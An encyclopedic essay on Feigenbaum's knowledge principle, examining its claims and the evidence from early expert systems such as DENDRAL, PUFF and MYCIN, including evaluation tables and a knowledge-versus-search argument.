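# Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle: Do Intellectual Tasks Require a Large Knowledge Base?

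## What the knowledge principle claims

The knowledge principle is the thesis in artificial intelligence (AI) that a program does a difficult intellectual task well mainly because of what it knows about the task, and only secondarily because of how well it reasons. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University who won the 1994 Turing Award, reached this view in the late 1960s through his work on DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The principle guided the builders of expert systems, programs that do a specialist's job by applying rules that engineers have obtained from specialists. In the 1980s it also became the main argument for building very large stores of knowledge.

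Feigenbaum was arguing against the school that had trained him. Early AI researchers mostly expected a program's power to come from general methods of reasoning. Their main example was the General Problem Solver (GPS), the work of Allen Newell and of Herbert Simon, who had supervised Feigenbaum's doctorate. GPS compared its current position with its goal, picked out a difference between them, and used a table to find an action that would reduce it. Only the table changed from one kind of problem to the next. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalled that such a table held perhaps two dozen facts. The other standard example was the Advice Taker, a program that John McCarthy proposed in the late 1950s and that would have deduced what to do from statements in logic. Researchers in this camp accepted that knowledge was useful, but they disagreed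 with Feigenbaum about whether knowledge or reasoning methods contributed more to a program's power, and therefore about which to work on. Simon, for example, read a great many chess books while his colleagues programmed a chess player, and Feigenbaum liked to think of him as the first "knowledge engineer".

### Rules, engines and search

That question has a clear meaning for expert systems because they have two parts. The knowledge base stores facts, rules and heuristics, written out in a form the program can use. The inference engine applies them to a problem.

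Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, opened with PUFF, a small system that shows the division well. PUFF diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests, and its knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules that engineers had worked out with a lung physiologist. With the medical shorthand spelled out, one rule is roughly that if the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, gas transfer from the lungs to the blood is at least mildly impaired, total lung capacity is at least 110 percent of the predicted value, and the share of air left behind after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale where 1.0 is definite) of emphysema.

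PUFF's inference engine worked backwards. It started from a possible conclusion such as emphysema, found the rules that would establish it, and checked their conditions. Some conditions were measurements. Others, such as "at least mildly obstructed", could be the conclusions of further rules, which the engine worked back through until it reached the patient's data. The engineers took this engine from MYCIN, an earlier system for infections, and replaced MYCIN's rules about infectious diseases with rules about lungs.

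The emphysema rule is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but can fail, which is why it carries a 0.9. Heuristics matter most when a program has to search for an answer by generating candidate solutions and testing them. A program looking for the structure of a molecule can list every way of joining the atoms and check each one against the data, but the number of ways grows very rapidly as atoms are added. Chemists know that two oxygen atoms bonded to each other make a peroxide, and that peroxides are unstable. A one-line rule based on this knowledge greatly reduces the search, because the program can discard every arrangement containing such a pair and everything it would have built from those arrangements.

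Facts about peroxides and emphysema are domain knowledge, which is specific to one field or task. Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows and rarely states, for instance that water flows downhill.

Much of the newer evidence on the principle concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A very large set of numerical weights, called parameters, determines how a model behaves. Parametric knowledge consists of the facts a model can produce from its parameters without looking anything up. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Retrieval means fetching text or facts from a store outside the model while it works on a question. A language model has no separate rule file that engineers could remove and replace, as PUFF's engineers did with MYCIN's. Its knowledge and methods are stored in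 the same parameters, so it is much harder to tell which of the two produced a good answer.

### From a "law of nature" to a principle

Feigenbaum (1968) first put the idea as a trade-off in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field for a congress in Edinburgh. He described a kind of "law of nature" in existing programs: the wider the range of problems a program could take on, the less power it had on any of them, and power grew with information specific to the task. By power he meant finding solutions, and finding them efficiently. Newell, a founder of the opposing school, agreed, and a year later he explained that every extra condition in the statement of a problem is one more thing a method can exploit. The trade-off did not specify how much knowledge a program needs.

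The slogan "in the knowledge lies the power" dates from the same year. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that in the spring of 1968 he had to write a paper for a workshop run by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, and asked himself what the DENDRAL group had really done. For two years they had been adding more and more chemistry to a fairly ordinary generate-and-test program, and its answers had kept improving. He summed this up in the slogan, borrowing from Francis Bacon, though he knew Bacon meant political power.

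It is slightly unclear which paper first published the generalization. When Feigenbaum gave his papers to Stanford, he attached a note to a 1971 paper identifying it as the first publication of "knowledge is power". He added that the talk was in 1968 and that the paper appeared in the fourth volume of the series *Machine Intelligence*. But Stanford's list of his publications puts the 1971 paper in volume six and a different DENDRAL paper, from 1969, in volume four. He probably confused the two papers, in which case the idea reached print in 1969 rather than 1971.

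*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) is more moderate than its reputation. It describes two extreme positions. One relies on universal methods, such as those of GPS and the Advice Taker. The other, the "big switch hypothesis", holds that a system achieves generality by lining up many specialists and switching between them as the problem changes. Supporters of the switch view thought general problem solvers too weak for high performance. They pointed out that even human beings, the best general problem solvers available, are shallow outside their specialities; a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. The paper then proposes a synthesis, the approach used in DENDRAL, which kept its general procedures but tried specialist rules first, and returned to the general procedures when it had no specialist for a family of molecules. Feigenbaum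 and his colleagues thought this default was perhaps the most important position on the switch.

Six years later Feigenbaum quoted the passage about general problem solvers being too weak as the group's own answer. He began the quotation just after the words "In this view", which showed that the original was describing one extreme. He left out the synthesis and made a firmer claim, that the power of an intelligent program comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge and only "very secondarily" from the generality and power of the inference method. Programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He still presented this as a hypothesis from experience. He also quoted Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT, who saw the whole field turning from the search for a few powerful techniques to the problem of representing large amounts of knowledge. By his account, people in 1967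 had usually reacted to DENDRAL by saying that it sounded like good chemistry and asking what it had to do with AI.

By 1987 the hypothesis had become a principle, on the ground that it had received so much confirmation. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) defined it formally in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. By their definition, when a system understands and acts like an expert, it does so "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes concepts, facts, representations, methods, models, metaphors, and heuristics about the system's domain. They emphasized the word "specific" because they thought only a small part of an expert's knowledge could be generalized across fields without losing most of its power. Douglas Lenat, a former student of Feigenbaum's, had by then begun Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

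### Five claims in one

The 1987 paper makes at least five claims, and each could be wrong independently of the others. It also argues that AI research should consist of building programs that can prove their makers wrong, so examining the claims separately is in keeping with its own view of research.

The principle's central claim is that knowledge matters more than method. The word "primarily" makes this a comparison, so a fair test varies one while holding the other fixed. Evidence against it would be a system that reaches expert level with a good general method and very little knowledge of the field, or large gains from a better general method when the knowledge stays the same. Because the definition of knowledge includes methods, a program that improves by using a chemist's cleverer way of reading spectra counts as support for the principle. Only methods that work across many fields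 can count against it. Lenat and Feigenbaum also exempted several kinds of task: perception and movement, some tasks that have to run in small slices of real time, tasks for which an adequate algorithm already exists, and tasks that nobody can yet do well. They even granted that for a fixed target such as beating all humans at chess, enough raw speed might succeed without any of their hypotheses. This leaves hard work that human experts do well and for which no adequate algorithm exists, which is still most of medicine, law, engineering and science.

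The claim that the knowledge must be specific is separate, because a system could owe everything to knowledge and still need only a modest stock of general truths, from which it derived the particulars as needed. If general education alone brought a program or a person to specialist level in one field after another, that would count against the specificity claim. A single language model that performs well in medicine, tax law and chemistry does not settle the question, because it may have absorbed the particulars of all three from its training text. It could be another form of the big switch, with all the specialists combined in one set of weights.

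The principle also requires much of the knowledge to be explicit. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed a system to hold some knowledge in "compiled" forms, in which the original statements are no longer visible. They wanted the rest spelled out because builders can never be sure how a piece of knowledge will be used or what will be added later, and because a system can use other rules to check, correct and draw analogies from a rule only if that rule is stored as a separate object. This requirement assumes that experts' knowledge can be stated. Feigenbaum wrote in 1977 that an expert knows more than he is aware of knowing, but he thought patient questioning about particular cases would bring it out. Thirty years later he told the Computer History Museum that he did not believe in tacit knowledge, the kind that supposedly cannot be put into words. A language model that does expert work seems to count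 against him, because nobody can read out its knowledge as statements. It could refute the requirement for explicit knowledge without weakening the claim about knowledge and method, and might even strengthen that claim.

The breadth hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. It was a response to the brittleness of expert systems, which did well up to the edge of their rules and then failed absurdly. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. A factory-scheduling program could not handle a hole drilled through the base plate of a milling machine, whereas most people would see that the machine could still take large parts but would lose small ones through the hole. An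 engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can look for leaks, by analogy with plumbing, or fall back on general tactics such as turning it off and on or hitting it. The proposed fallback was general knowledge, rather than the general procedures that DENDRAL used in 1971 when its specialists ran out.

The authors did not see the breadth hypothesis as a retreat from specificity, because most of the power would still come from expertise in the task. They claimed overwhelming evidence for the knowledge principle and strong evidence for breadth, and said they would have called the hypothesis a principle too if they had as much hard evidence for it. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a narrow system that copes gracefully with surprises, or one that stays brittle despite an enormous stock of general knowledge.

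The boldest of the five claims is called "Knowledge is All There Is". It holds that intelligence requires no sophisticated, still undiscovered control structure, meaning whatever decides which step a program takes next. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave two reasons. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and other methods well enough that knowledge was the bottleneck. They also argued that strategies are themselves pieces of knowledge, so a system can pick one, follow it for a while, monitor its progress and switch when another piece of knowledge suggests a change. The first reason is a factual claim that would be wrong if a new way of learning or reasoning produced a jump in ability without adding to the facts available to the system. A reasoning model that clearly beats the language model it was built from, on questions that call for no new facts, would be evidence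 of this kind. The second reason is harder to test because of the problem with the definition discussed earlier. If every strategy counts as knowledge once somebody writes it down, no discovery about strategy can show that knowledge was not enough.

### Two meanings of "large"

The formal definition in the 1987 paper does not mention the size of the knowledge base, but the abstract says more loosely that a program "must know a great deal about the world" to do a complex task well. The paper gives two very different answers to how much knowledge that is.

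Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a program needs 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to perform a single expert task as well as a competent practitioner. After that point, they believed, each added rule begins to matter less, and about as many again would take the program much of the way to full expertise. PUFF, with 55 rules, is near the bottom of this range. Fifty rules is more than GPS's two dozen facts, but it fits on a few sheets of paper, so "large" is an odd word for it. The principle could be true of most expert work even if a small team can write the necessary knowledge bases in months.

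Breadth was another matter. There the estimate was a little under a million frames, a frame being a record that gathers what the system holds about one concept under named headings. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected such a store to cost about two centuries of human labour, $50 million and a decade. They cited three recent estimates that all came out near a million:

- The Cyc project counted 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, which makes 900,000.
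- A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary counted 200,000 words, with one frame for each word in each of a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky of MIT supposed that a person commits four things to long-term memory every hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that the paper allows for growing up, that gives 800,000.

These are rough estimates, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since each multiplies a guess by a convenient round number. Counting the brain's neurons and synapses gave far larger totals, which the authors set aside because nobody knew how memories are stored in them. They also thought a system could manage with 20 to 50 percent of the million or so pieces of common knowledge. They argued that a listener who keeps failing to recognise what you mention is missing too much, and they admitted that, for lack of data, they had assumed useful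 analogies are spread evenly over everything people know. Rules and frames are different units, so the two answers have no exact ratio, but the broad store is something like a thousand times the size of the biggest ordinary expert system.

Later writers tend to quote the principle in a form that merges it with the breadth hypothesis. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, attribute to Feigenbaum the view that "High performance on intellectual tasks is based on a large knowledge base." This version replaces "specific" knowledge with a "large" amount of it. They wanted to know what a program needs to answer a young child's test questions. That is a matter of common sense, so it is closer to the breadth hypothesis than to the principle as first defined. Feigenbaum's own comments give their wording some support.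 In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, recorded as he went through his files with a Stanford archivist, he discussed a folder labelled "Large Knowledge Bases" and explained the knowledge principle as the view that intelligent systems extend their abilities by getting more knowledge.

A system that reached expert performance with a handful of domain facts and better search would count against the claim about the smaller knowledge base. The claim about the larger one would be weakened if a system handled unfamiliar situations across many fields with far fewer than a few hundred thousand entries. It would also be weakened if someone built the million-entry knowledge base and saw no marked improvement, since a significant one was promised.

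The knowledge principle does not specify where the knowledge has to be stored. The 1987 definition refers to knowledge a system "can bring to bear", which covers facts it looks up as well as facts it holds. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that once people and programs worked closely together, it would hardly matter which knowledge was in the person's head and which in the computer. If a small language model with a good library answered as well as a huge one working from memory, the result would be consistent with the knowledge principle. It would count against the further assumption, which is not in the 1987 definition, that a competent system has to store its large knowledge base internally.

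## Evidence from the first expert systems

Feigenbaum and his colleagues drew the knowledge principle from programs they had built, so those programs are the first place to look for evidence. DENDRAL is the oldest and best documented, and its builders published enough data to show how each piece of chemical knowledge affected its performance.

### How DENDRAL finds a structure

Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how the atoms are joined. To find out, they can put a sample in a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum shows how abundant the fragments of each mass are. The chemist then has to work out which molecule would have broken into those fragments. This is hard because several different breaks can produce the same peak, and because the theory predicts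 a spectrum from a known structure, so the chemist has to work backwards.

Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who was working on NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, wanted a machine that could work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. He had already devised an algorithm that lists every possible way of joining a given set of atoms, each exactly once. This algorithm became the core of DENDRAL's Structure Generator, which left out arrangements that chemists know to be unstable, such as the peroxides.

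In the early versions the generator also checked partial structures against the spectrum as it built them. It used a theory so crude that the group called it "zero-order". The theory assumed that every bond that can break does break, one at a time. For example, if the generator was about to build on a cluster of two carbons, three hydrogens and two oxygens (mass 59) and the spectrum had no peak at 59, it dropped the cluster and everything it would have built from it. A separate program, the Predictor, used a much fuller theory of how molecules fragment. It predicted a spectrum for each surviving candidate, threw out the candidates that fitted badly, and ranked the rest.

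Feigenbaum and colleagues tried this on five amino acids:

| Amino acid | Possible structures | Chemically plausible | Left after the check against the spectrum | Rank of the correct structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

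For leucine, the stability rules removed about two-thirds of the possibilities, and the zero-order theory removed over 90 percent of what remained. The Predictor then excluded 277 of the last 288 candidates and ranked the correct one tied for second among the remaining 11. That is a good result for such rough chemistry. But all of this knowledge worked by removing candidates, and the correct structure was on the list because Lederberg's algorithm had generated every possible structure.

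### What the specialised rules added

Amino acids are a favourable case. They contain several atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, so the stability rules can eliminate some candidates, and the zero-order theory happens to be roughly true of them. Ketones, ethers and amines have only one such atom, so the stability rules eliminate none. The generator produced too many candidates for these families, and the Predictor was too slow to test them all.

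The group's solution was to have the program analyze the spectrum before generating any candidates. A new component, the Planner, held rules for particular chemical families, such as ketones. A ketone has a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen (a CO group), with a carbon chain on each side. For example, 2-butanone has a mass of 72 and tends to break on one side of the CO or the other, leaving the CO attached to the short chain (mass 43) or the long one (mass 57). Both fragments include the CO, which has a mass of 28, so their masses add up to 72 plus 28. The Planner looked for pairs of peaks that added up in this way, and for strong peaks 28 units below each, where a fragment had gone on to lose its CO. These peaks gave it the weights of the two chains, so the generator had to build only chains of those weights. This cut the candidates from 11 to 1 for 2-butanone and from 698 to 4 for 3-octanone,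 where the Predictor ranked the right one first.

Amines were harder because nitrogen forms three bonds to oxygen's two, so the atoms can be arranged in many more ways. Simply extending the ketone approach was "grossly inadequate". The team therefore listed 31 groups of atoms that could surround the nitrogen, each with its own tests against the spectrum, and added rules for interpreting data from a second instrument. The average amine problem then took half a second of computer time, compared with a few minutes for the average ketone or ether problem. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods solved amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones.

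Much of the chemistry behind the 30,000 was already in the program. By the group's own account, the theoretical knowledge needed for amines had moved from its general form in the Predictor ("first principles") into special forms in the Planner ("cookbook recipes"). For amines and several other families, they wrote a program, the Planning Rule Generator, that deduced the special rules from a part of the general theory they had selected. A good deal of the gain therefore came from putting existing knowledge into a form that could cut the search early, rather than from adding knowledge.

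A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. When the zero-order theory broke down on harder families, the group had the generator call the Predictor whenever it needed to check a partial structure. The program now had its best theory at every step, but it still did not work. The Predictor was slow and the generator called it constantly. Worse, the theory was strongest on how the ends of a molecule break off, while the generator started at the centre and worked outwards, so the theory was least useful at the start, when it could have saved the most work. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought considerable reprogramming could have fixed the mismatch.

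This was the closest DENDRAL came to a test with the knowledge held fixed, and the program's success depended on how it used that knowledge. The result is consistent with the Knowledge Principle, because the 1987 definition counts methods and representations as knowledge, but it contradicts a simpler version in which having the facts is enough.

### From 43 million candidates to one

The best-known DENDRAL example is an amine with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogens and one nitrogen, or C20H43N. Lenat and Feigenbaum used it in 1987 to show how each source of knowledge reduced the number of structures the program had to consider:

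| Source of knowledge | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

They remarked that search order no longer matters when only one candidate is left. A computer with 43 million processors might have matched the speed-up by brute force. They wrote that in 1965 one could instead talk to the chemists who routinely solved such problems.

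In the table, valences cut the list by two-thirds, the mass-spectrum rules cut what remained to about an eleventh, and first principles removed another sixth. The last step cut the list more than a million-fold. Unlike the others, it added new data as well as new knowledge. NMR is a separate measurement, made with a different instrument, that can show how many CH3 groups a molecule contains and how many of them are attached to the nitrogen.

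For this compound, you can check by hand how much the NMR reading tells you. The 1971 results identify it as a nitrogen atom carrying two CH3 groups and a straight chain of 18 carbons. Suppose the NMR reading shows two CH3 groups on the nitrogen and one elsewhere. The number of hydrogens rules out rings and double bonds, so every free end of a carbon chain must be a CH3. The other 18 carbons include only one CH3, so they have only one free end and must form an unbranched chain attached to the nitrogen at the other end. This argument leaves only one possible structure, using valences and the NMR reading without the mass-spectrum rules.

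So the table is weaker evidence than it looks that the program needed a large stock of chemical knowledge. Feigenbaum described the last step as adding a source of "data and knowledge", and said the theory for interpreting the NMR data was simple. He also said the effect was not a fluke, since it appeared dozens of times in later analyses. A little knowledge that lets a program use a very informative measurement can help more than a lot of knowledge about a less informative one. With the mass spectrum alone, human experts did no better on these amines than the program, and perhaps did worse.

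### How DENDRAL compared with chemists

*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) reports an early test of the program against graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow on three spectra. On the second, the program found the right structure and the postdoctoral fellow missed it, while two students could only narrow the answer to sets of two and four structures that included it. On the third, the program missed the right structure and the fellow narrowed the answer to two structures, one of them correct. The program took two to five minutes per problem and the chemists 15 to 40. Three problems are too few to rank the participants, and the specialists who judged the program as good as students and postdoctoral fellows were, by the paper's own account, sympathetic.

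In 1977 Feigenbaum claimed that DENDRAL was usually faster and more accurate than expert chemists within the few families of compounds for which it had specialist rules. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective that Feigenbaum co-wrote, judged the full program equal to chemists who were not experts, again only for families whose chemistry it covered. The later, much more modest judgement is probably safer, since Feigenbaum and his co-authors no longer had a grant to win and had seen how little chemists used the program. They admitted that its effect on organic chemistry had been quite limited.

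Chemists used CONGEN, a version of the generator that took its constraints from the user, more than any other part. Feigenbaum thought no human could match it at listing the structures that fit a given set of constraints. Its strength was exhaustive enumeration; it contained little specialist chemistry and relied on the chemist using it for that knowledge. Lindsay and colleagues called such a generator indispensable to their approach and noted that most applications have none. They also wrote that the algorithm was a specialised form of knowledge, though one that nobody could easily write as rules. If they are right, even a clever algorithm can count as support for the knowledge principle.

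In an informal study, the Stanford group took about a dozen published papers and gave CONGEN the constraints that each paper listed. The program often found other structures that fitted just as well. In all but one case the published answer turned out to be right, presumably because the chemists had used knowledge that they left out of the paper.

### Getting the rules out of experts

Someone had to make that kind of knowledge explicit. Lederberg built the first version of DENDRAL with his own knowledge of chemistry, then showed it to Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry at Stanford. According to Lindsay and colleagues, Djerassi saw how stupid the program was, but also that it ran. The obvious next question was what he knew that the program lacked. He assigned chemists from his laboratory to the project, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked with the programmer Bruce Buchanan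 almost every day. Michie suggested calling this sort of work "epistemological engineering", which Feigenbaum shortened to "knowledge engineering".

Buchanan and colleagues described how the sessions went in a reconstructed conversation about ketones. The chemist says that three processes dominate and assumes this is clear, but the programmer does not know which bond "alpha-cleavage" refers to. By the next session the chemist has been reading the literature and has remembered two things he forgot to mention, while the program is making a mistake that they eventually trace to the programmer's misunderstanding. The group called this slow process one of the biggest bottlenecks in the project. It became much faster once they began to separate the chemistry from the code that used it. A chemist could then ask for a change to a table entry, see the result, and repeat this many times in an hour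 or two.

Lindsay and colleagues put the total effort at thousands of hours. The resulting body of knowledge was small enough for one person to read in an afternoon. They counted roughly 50 rules for interpreting spectra, about 20 classes of unstable structure, and about a dozen reactions, along with a good deal of code for handling chemical graphs. They warned that such a count was a poor measure of how much a program knows, since the concept of valence alone was spread across many subprograms.

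PUFF, the lung program, took far less time to build. The engineers and the physiologist drew its 55 rules from 100 cases chosen to cover the range of lung diseases, adding rules whenever a new case exposed a gap. This took under 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. They then tested the program on 150 other cases. PUFF and the expert agreed in about 90 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the disease and on whether severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree.

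Testing on fresh cases was good practice because it ruled out the possibility that the rules fit only the first hundred. But the benchmark was an expert's reading of the same data. If that expert was the physiologist who had supplied the rules, the test measured how faithfully the engineers had copied his judgment, which another physiologist might have disputed.

### MYCIN against the doctors

MYCIN advised on treating serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. The project's early evaluation was encouraging, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and specialists disagreed about the best treatment in each case.

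*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones in a blind test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial origin. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

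| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
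| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings in 80, too small to be meaningful with only ten cases. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, as expected given that the student scored 30 percent. The study does establish that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists and much better than the trainees. MYCIN also achieved its results with fewer drugs than the treating doctors, who had prescribed several broad-spectrum antibiotics as a precaution.

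Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance partly to its detailed knowledge of meningitis, which they thought was up to date and more comprehensive than most physicians'. They also pointed out that the program was systematic, in that it never overlooked a rare disease and always asked for the important facts. It was systematic because its inference engine worked through all the relevant rules, so the study does not show how much of the score came from knowledge and how much from systematic procedure.

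### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN is a different sort of evidence because its reasoning had known faults. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for the strength of its conclusion, like the 0.9 in PUFF's emphysema rule. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the engine combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.4 and 0.5 made 0.7.

MYCIN's builders listed the problems with its method of combining certainty factors in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the MYCIN experiments. Certainty climbs towards 1 very quickly even when the evidence is weak, so ten rules of 0.3 together give 0.97. The original version also added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine good rules could bring the support to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199.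 Because MYCIN ignored any result that did not exceed 0.2, one contrary rule could cancel all the supporting ones. Around 1977 the builders changed the formula, and the same evidence then gave 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of the factors also contradicts the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

Yet the program performed well, and its builders wondered how much the certainty factors mattered. William Clancey, then a student on the project, analysed how sensitive MYCIN's behaviour was to them. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that tests found MYCIN relatively insensitive to its certainty factors, in part because it treats for every organism above 0.2. Lowering a factor from 0.9 to 0.6 makes no difference if the patient gets the drug either way.

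This fits the knowledge principle quite well. MYCIN matched specialists even though its reasoning was rough and theoretically unsound, and small changes to its certainty factors did little harm. Most of its competence therefore seems to have come from the links its rules made between findings and organisms. But the task was also forgiving, because MYCIN did not have to name a single best diagnosis. Its builders accepted that if it had, there would have been reason to doubt that the diagnosis with the highest certainty factor was the right one. Better reasoning under uncertainty might have mattered a great deal for such a task.

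### One engine, many sets of rules

The strongest argument from these systems comes from comparing them. PUFF ran on MYCIN's engine with different rules. The project called the engine without its rules EMYCIN and went on to build other systems on it. Changing the rules changed what a system was competent to do, while the engine stayed the same. This is close to a controlled experiment, and it shows that the engine contained no medical expertise and that expert performance on each task depended on rules about that task.

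R1 seems to extend the argument to another kind of inference engine. John McDermott wrote R1 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to work out how to put together the parts of a customer's computer order. DEC had been using and extending it since 1981. Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards, R1 reasoned forwards, applying every rule whose conditions the data met. Lenat and Feigenbaum cited both as systems with simple control and plenty of knowledge. Both ways of chaining rules worked, which suggests that the choice between them was not critical, but the tasks were too different to establish this.

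Early experiments that ran the same rules under widely different inference engines are hard to find. Swapping the rules while keeping the engine shows only that knowledge is necessary, which nobody in the debate seriously denied. Lindsay and colleagues granted that DENDRAL's success did not settle which approach was better.

The method also seems to have mattered more than the slogan suggests. When Feigenbaum's group began working out protein structures from X-ray data, in a project called CRYSALIS, they found that proteins were too complex for DENDRAL's systematic generation of candidate structures. They instead adapted a design that built up a hypothesis piece by piece. Because the group chose a method to suit each problem, "methods-poor" describes the individual programs better than the people who picked their methods.

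The choice of tasks also weakens the evidence. Lindsay and colleagues sensibly advised builders to choose narrow problems with a clear measure of success instead of general ones. But this means that the successful systems came from fields where specialists could state what they did as rules, and where a few dozen or a few hundred rules were enough. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and later about 500, most of the new ones on meningitis. The thousands of expert systems that Lenat and Feigenbaum mention are likewise a count of projects that people thought worth attempting, and it gives no information about those that failed.

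The early systems support only the smaller of the two meanings of "large". They reached specialist or near-specialist performance on narrow tasks with tens to hundreds of rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of performance rising steeply with knowledge and then levelling off, but it was a sketch with no data points. Measuring MYCIN's score on the same cases with 100, 200 and 500 rules would have given much better evidence.

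### Brittleness

The main argument that rules of this kind were not enough came from the same systems, which failed badly on cases just outside their rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the systems' competence as a high plateau with a sudden drop at the edge. People have an edge too, they wrote, but a person's plateau is much broader and the drop is gentler.

This happens because a rule fires whenever its conditions match, and the rules give the engine no way to detect that a case is of the wrong kind altogether. PUFF's emphysema rule has four conditions about a patient's breathing test, but none that checks whether the figures came from a patient. Its author had no reason to include that condition, because no physician would need it.

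DENDRAL behaved somewhat differently at the limits of its knowledge. Feigenbaum and colleagues said that it was an expert on some families of molecules and a novice or worse on most of chemistry. On an unfamiliar family, it could fall back on its general generator and Predictor, so it tended to end up with a long list of candidates or a problem too big to finish, whereas a program made only of rules might have given a confident wrong answer. This milder kind of failure came from a general method. But DENDRAL could also fail on families it had rules for. In an earlier version, the rules for ketones threw out the correct structure for two of the test compounds, and the builders had to revise them. Such rules are useful because they shrink the search by deleting candidates, but if they delete the right one, nothing later in the program can restore it.

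None of the evaluations could have measured brittleness, because Yu and colleagues' cases were all meningitis and PUFF's were all lung tests. A score of 65 or 95 percent on such cases does not show how the program would handle a patient who has something else. Lenat and Feigenbaum used invented examples to argue that programs fail at the edge of their field. The examples are convincing as illustrations, but they do not show how often working systems met such cases or how serious the failures were. For many of these systems, a warning that a case lay outside the program's field, or a human expert checking the output, would have been a much easier remedy than a store of common sense like Cyc's.

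## Knowledge against search: the theoretical argument and the test in games

In many expert systems, a few rules let the program avoid a long search. Lenat and Feigenbaum also gave a general argument, based on how quickly searches grow, for why this should happen on any hard enough problem.

### Why faster computers fall behind

Suppose a problem takes eight steps to solve (the depth), with ten choices at each step (the branching factor). A program with no knowledge of the problem may have to check 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences of choices. A computer a thousand times faster does this in a thousandth of the time, and the proportion saved is the same at any depth.

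Suppose a specialist can tell the program which seven of the ten choices are hopeless at each step. That leaves 3⁸ sequences, or 6,561. Applying the specialist's rules takes time, so assume that each check takes ten times as long. The table compares the two improvements, counting time in units of one check on the original computer.

| Depth | No knowledge | No knowledge, computer 1,000 times faster | Specialist's rules, original computer |
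|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 810 |
| 8 | 100 million | 100,000 | 65,610 |
| 16 | 10 quadrillion | 10 trillion | 430 million |

The faster computer wins up to depth seven, but from depth eight the rules win by a growing margin. This is what Lenat and Feigenbaum meant when they wrote that faster or more parallel hardware speeds up search by a constant factor, whereas knowledge may add a constant overhead but can "chip at the exponent". They expected parallel computers to help even less with work like medical research. A million researchers could not cure cancer a million times faster, because each experiment takes months and its results determine what to try next.

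The argument works only for knowledge that applies at every step of the search. A rule that rejects nine-tenths of the finished answers saves only a constant factor, which a computer ten times faster would match. DENDRAL's rules for particular chemical families were so valuable because they narrowed the search before the generator had built any candidate structures.

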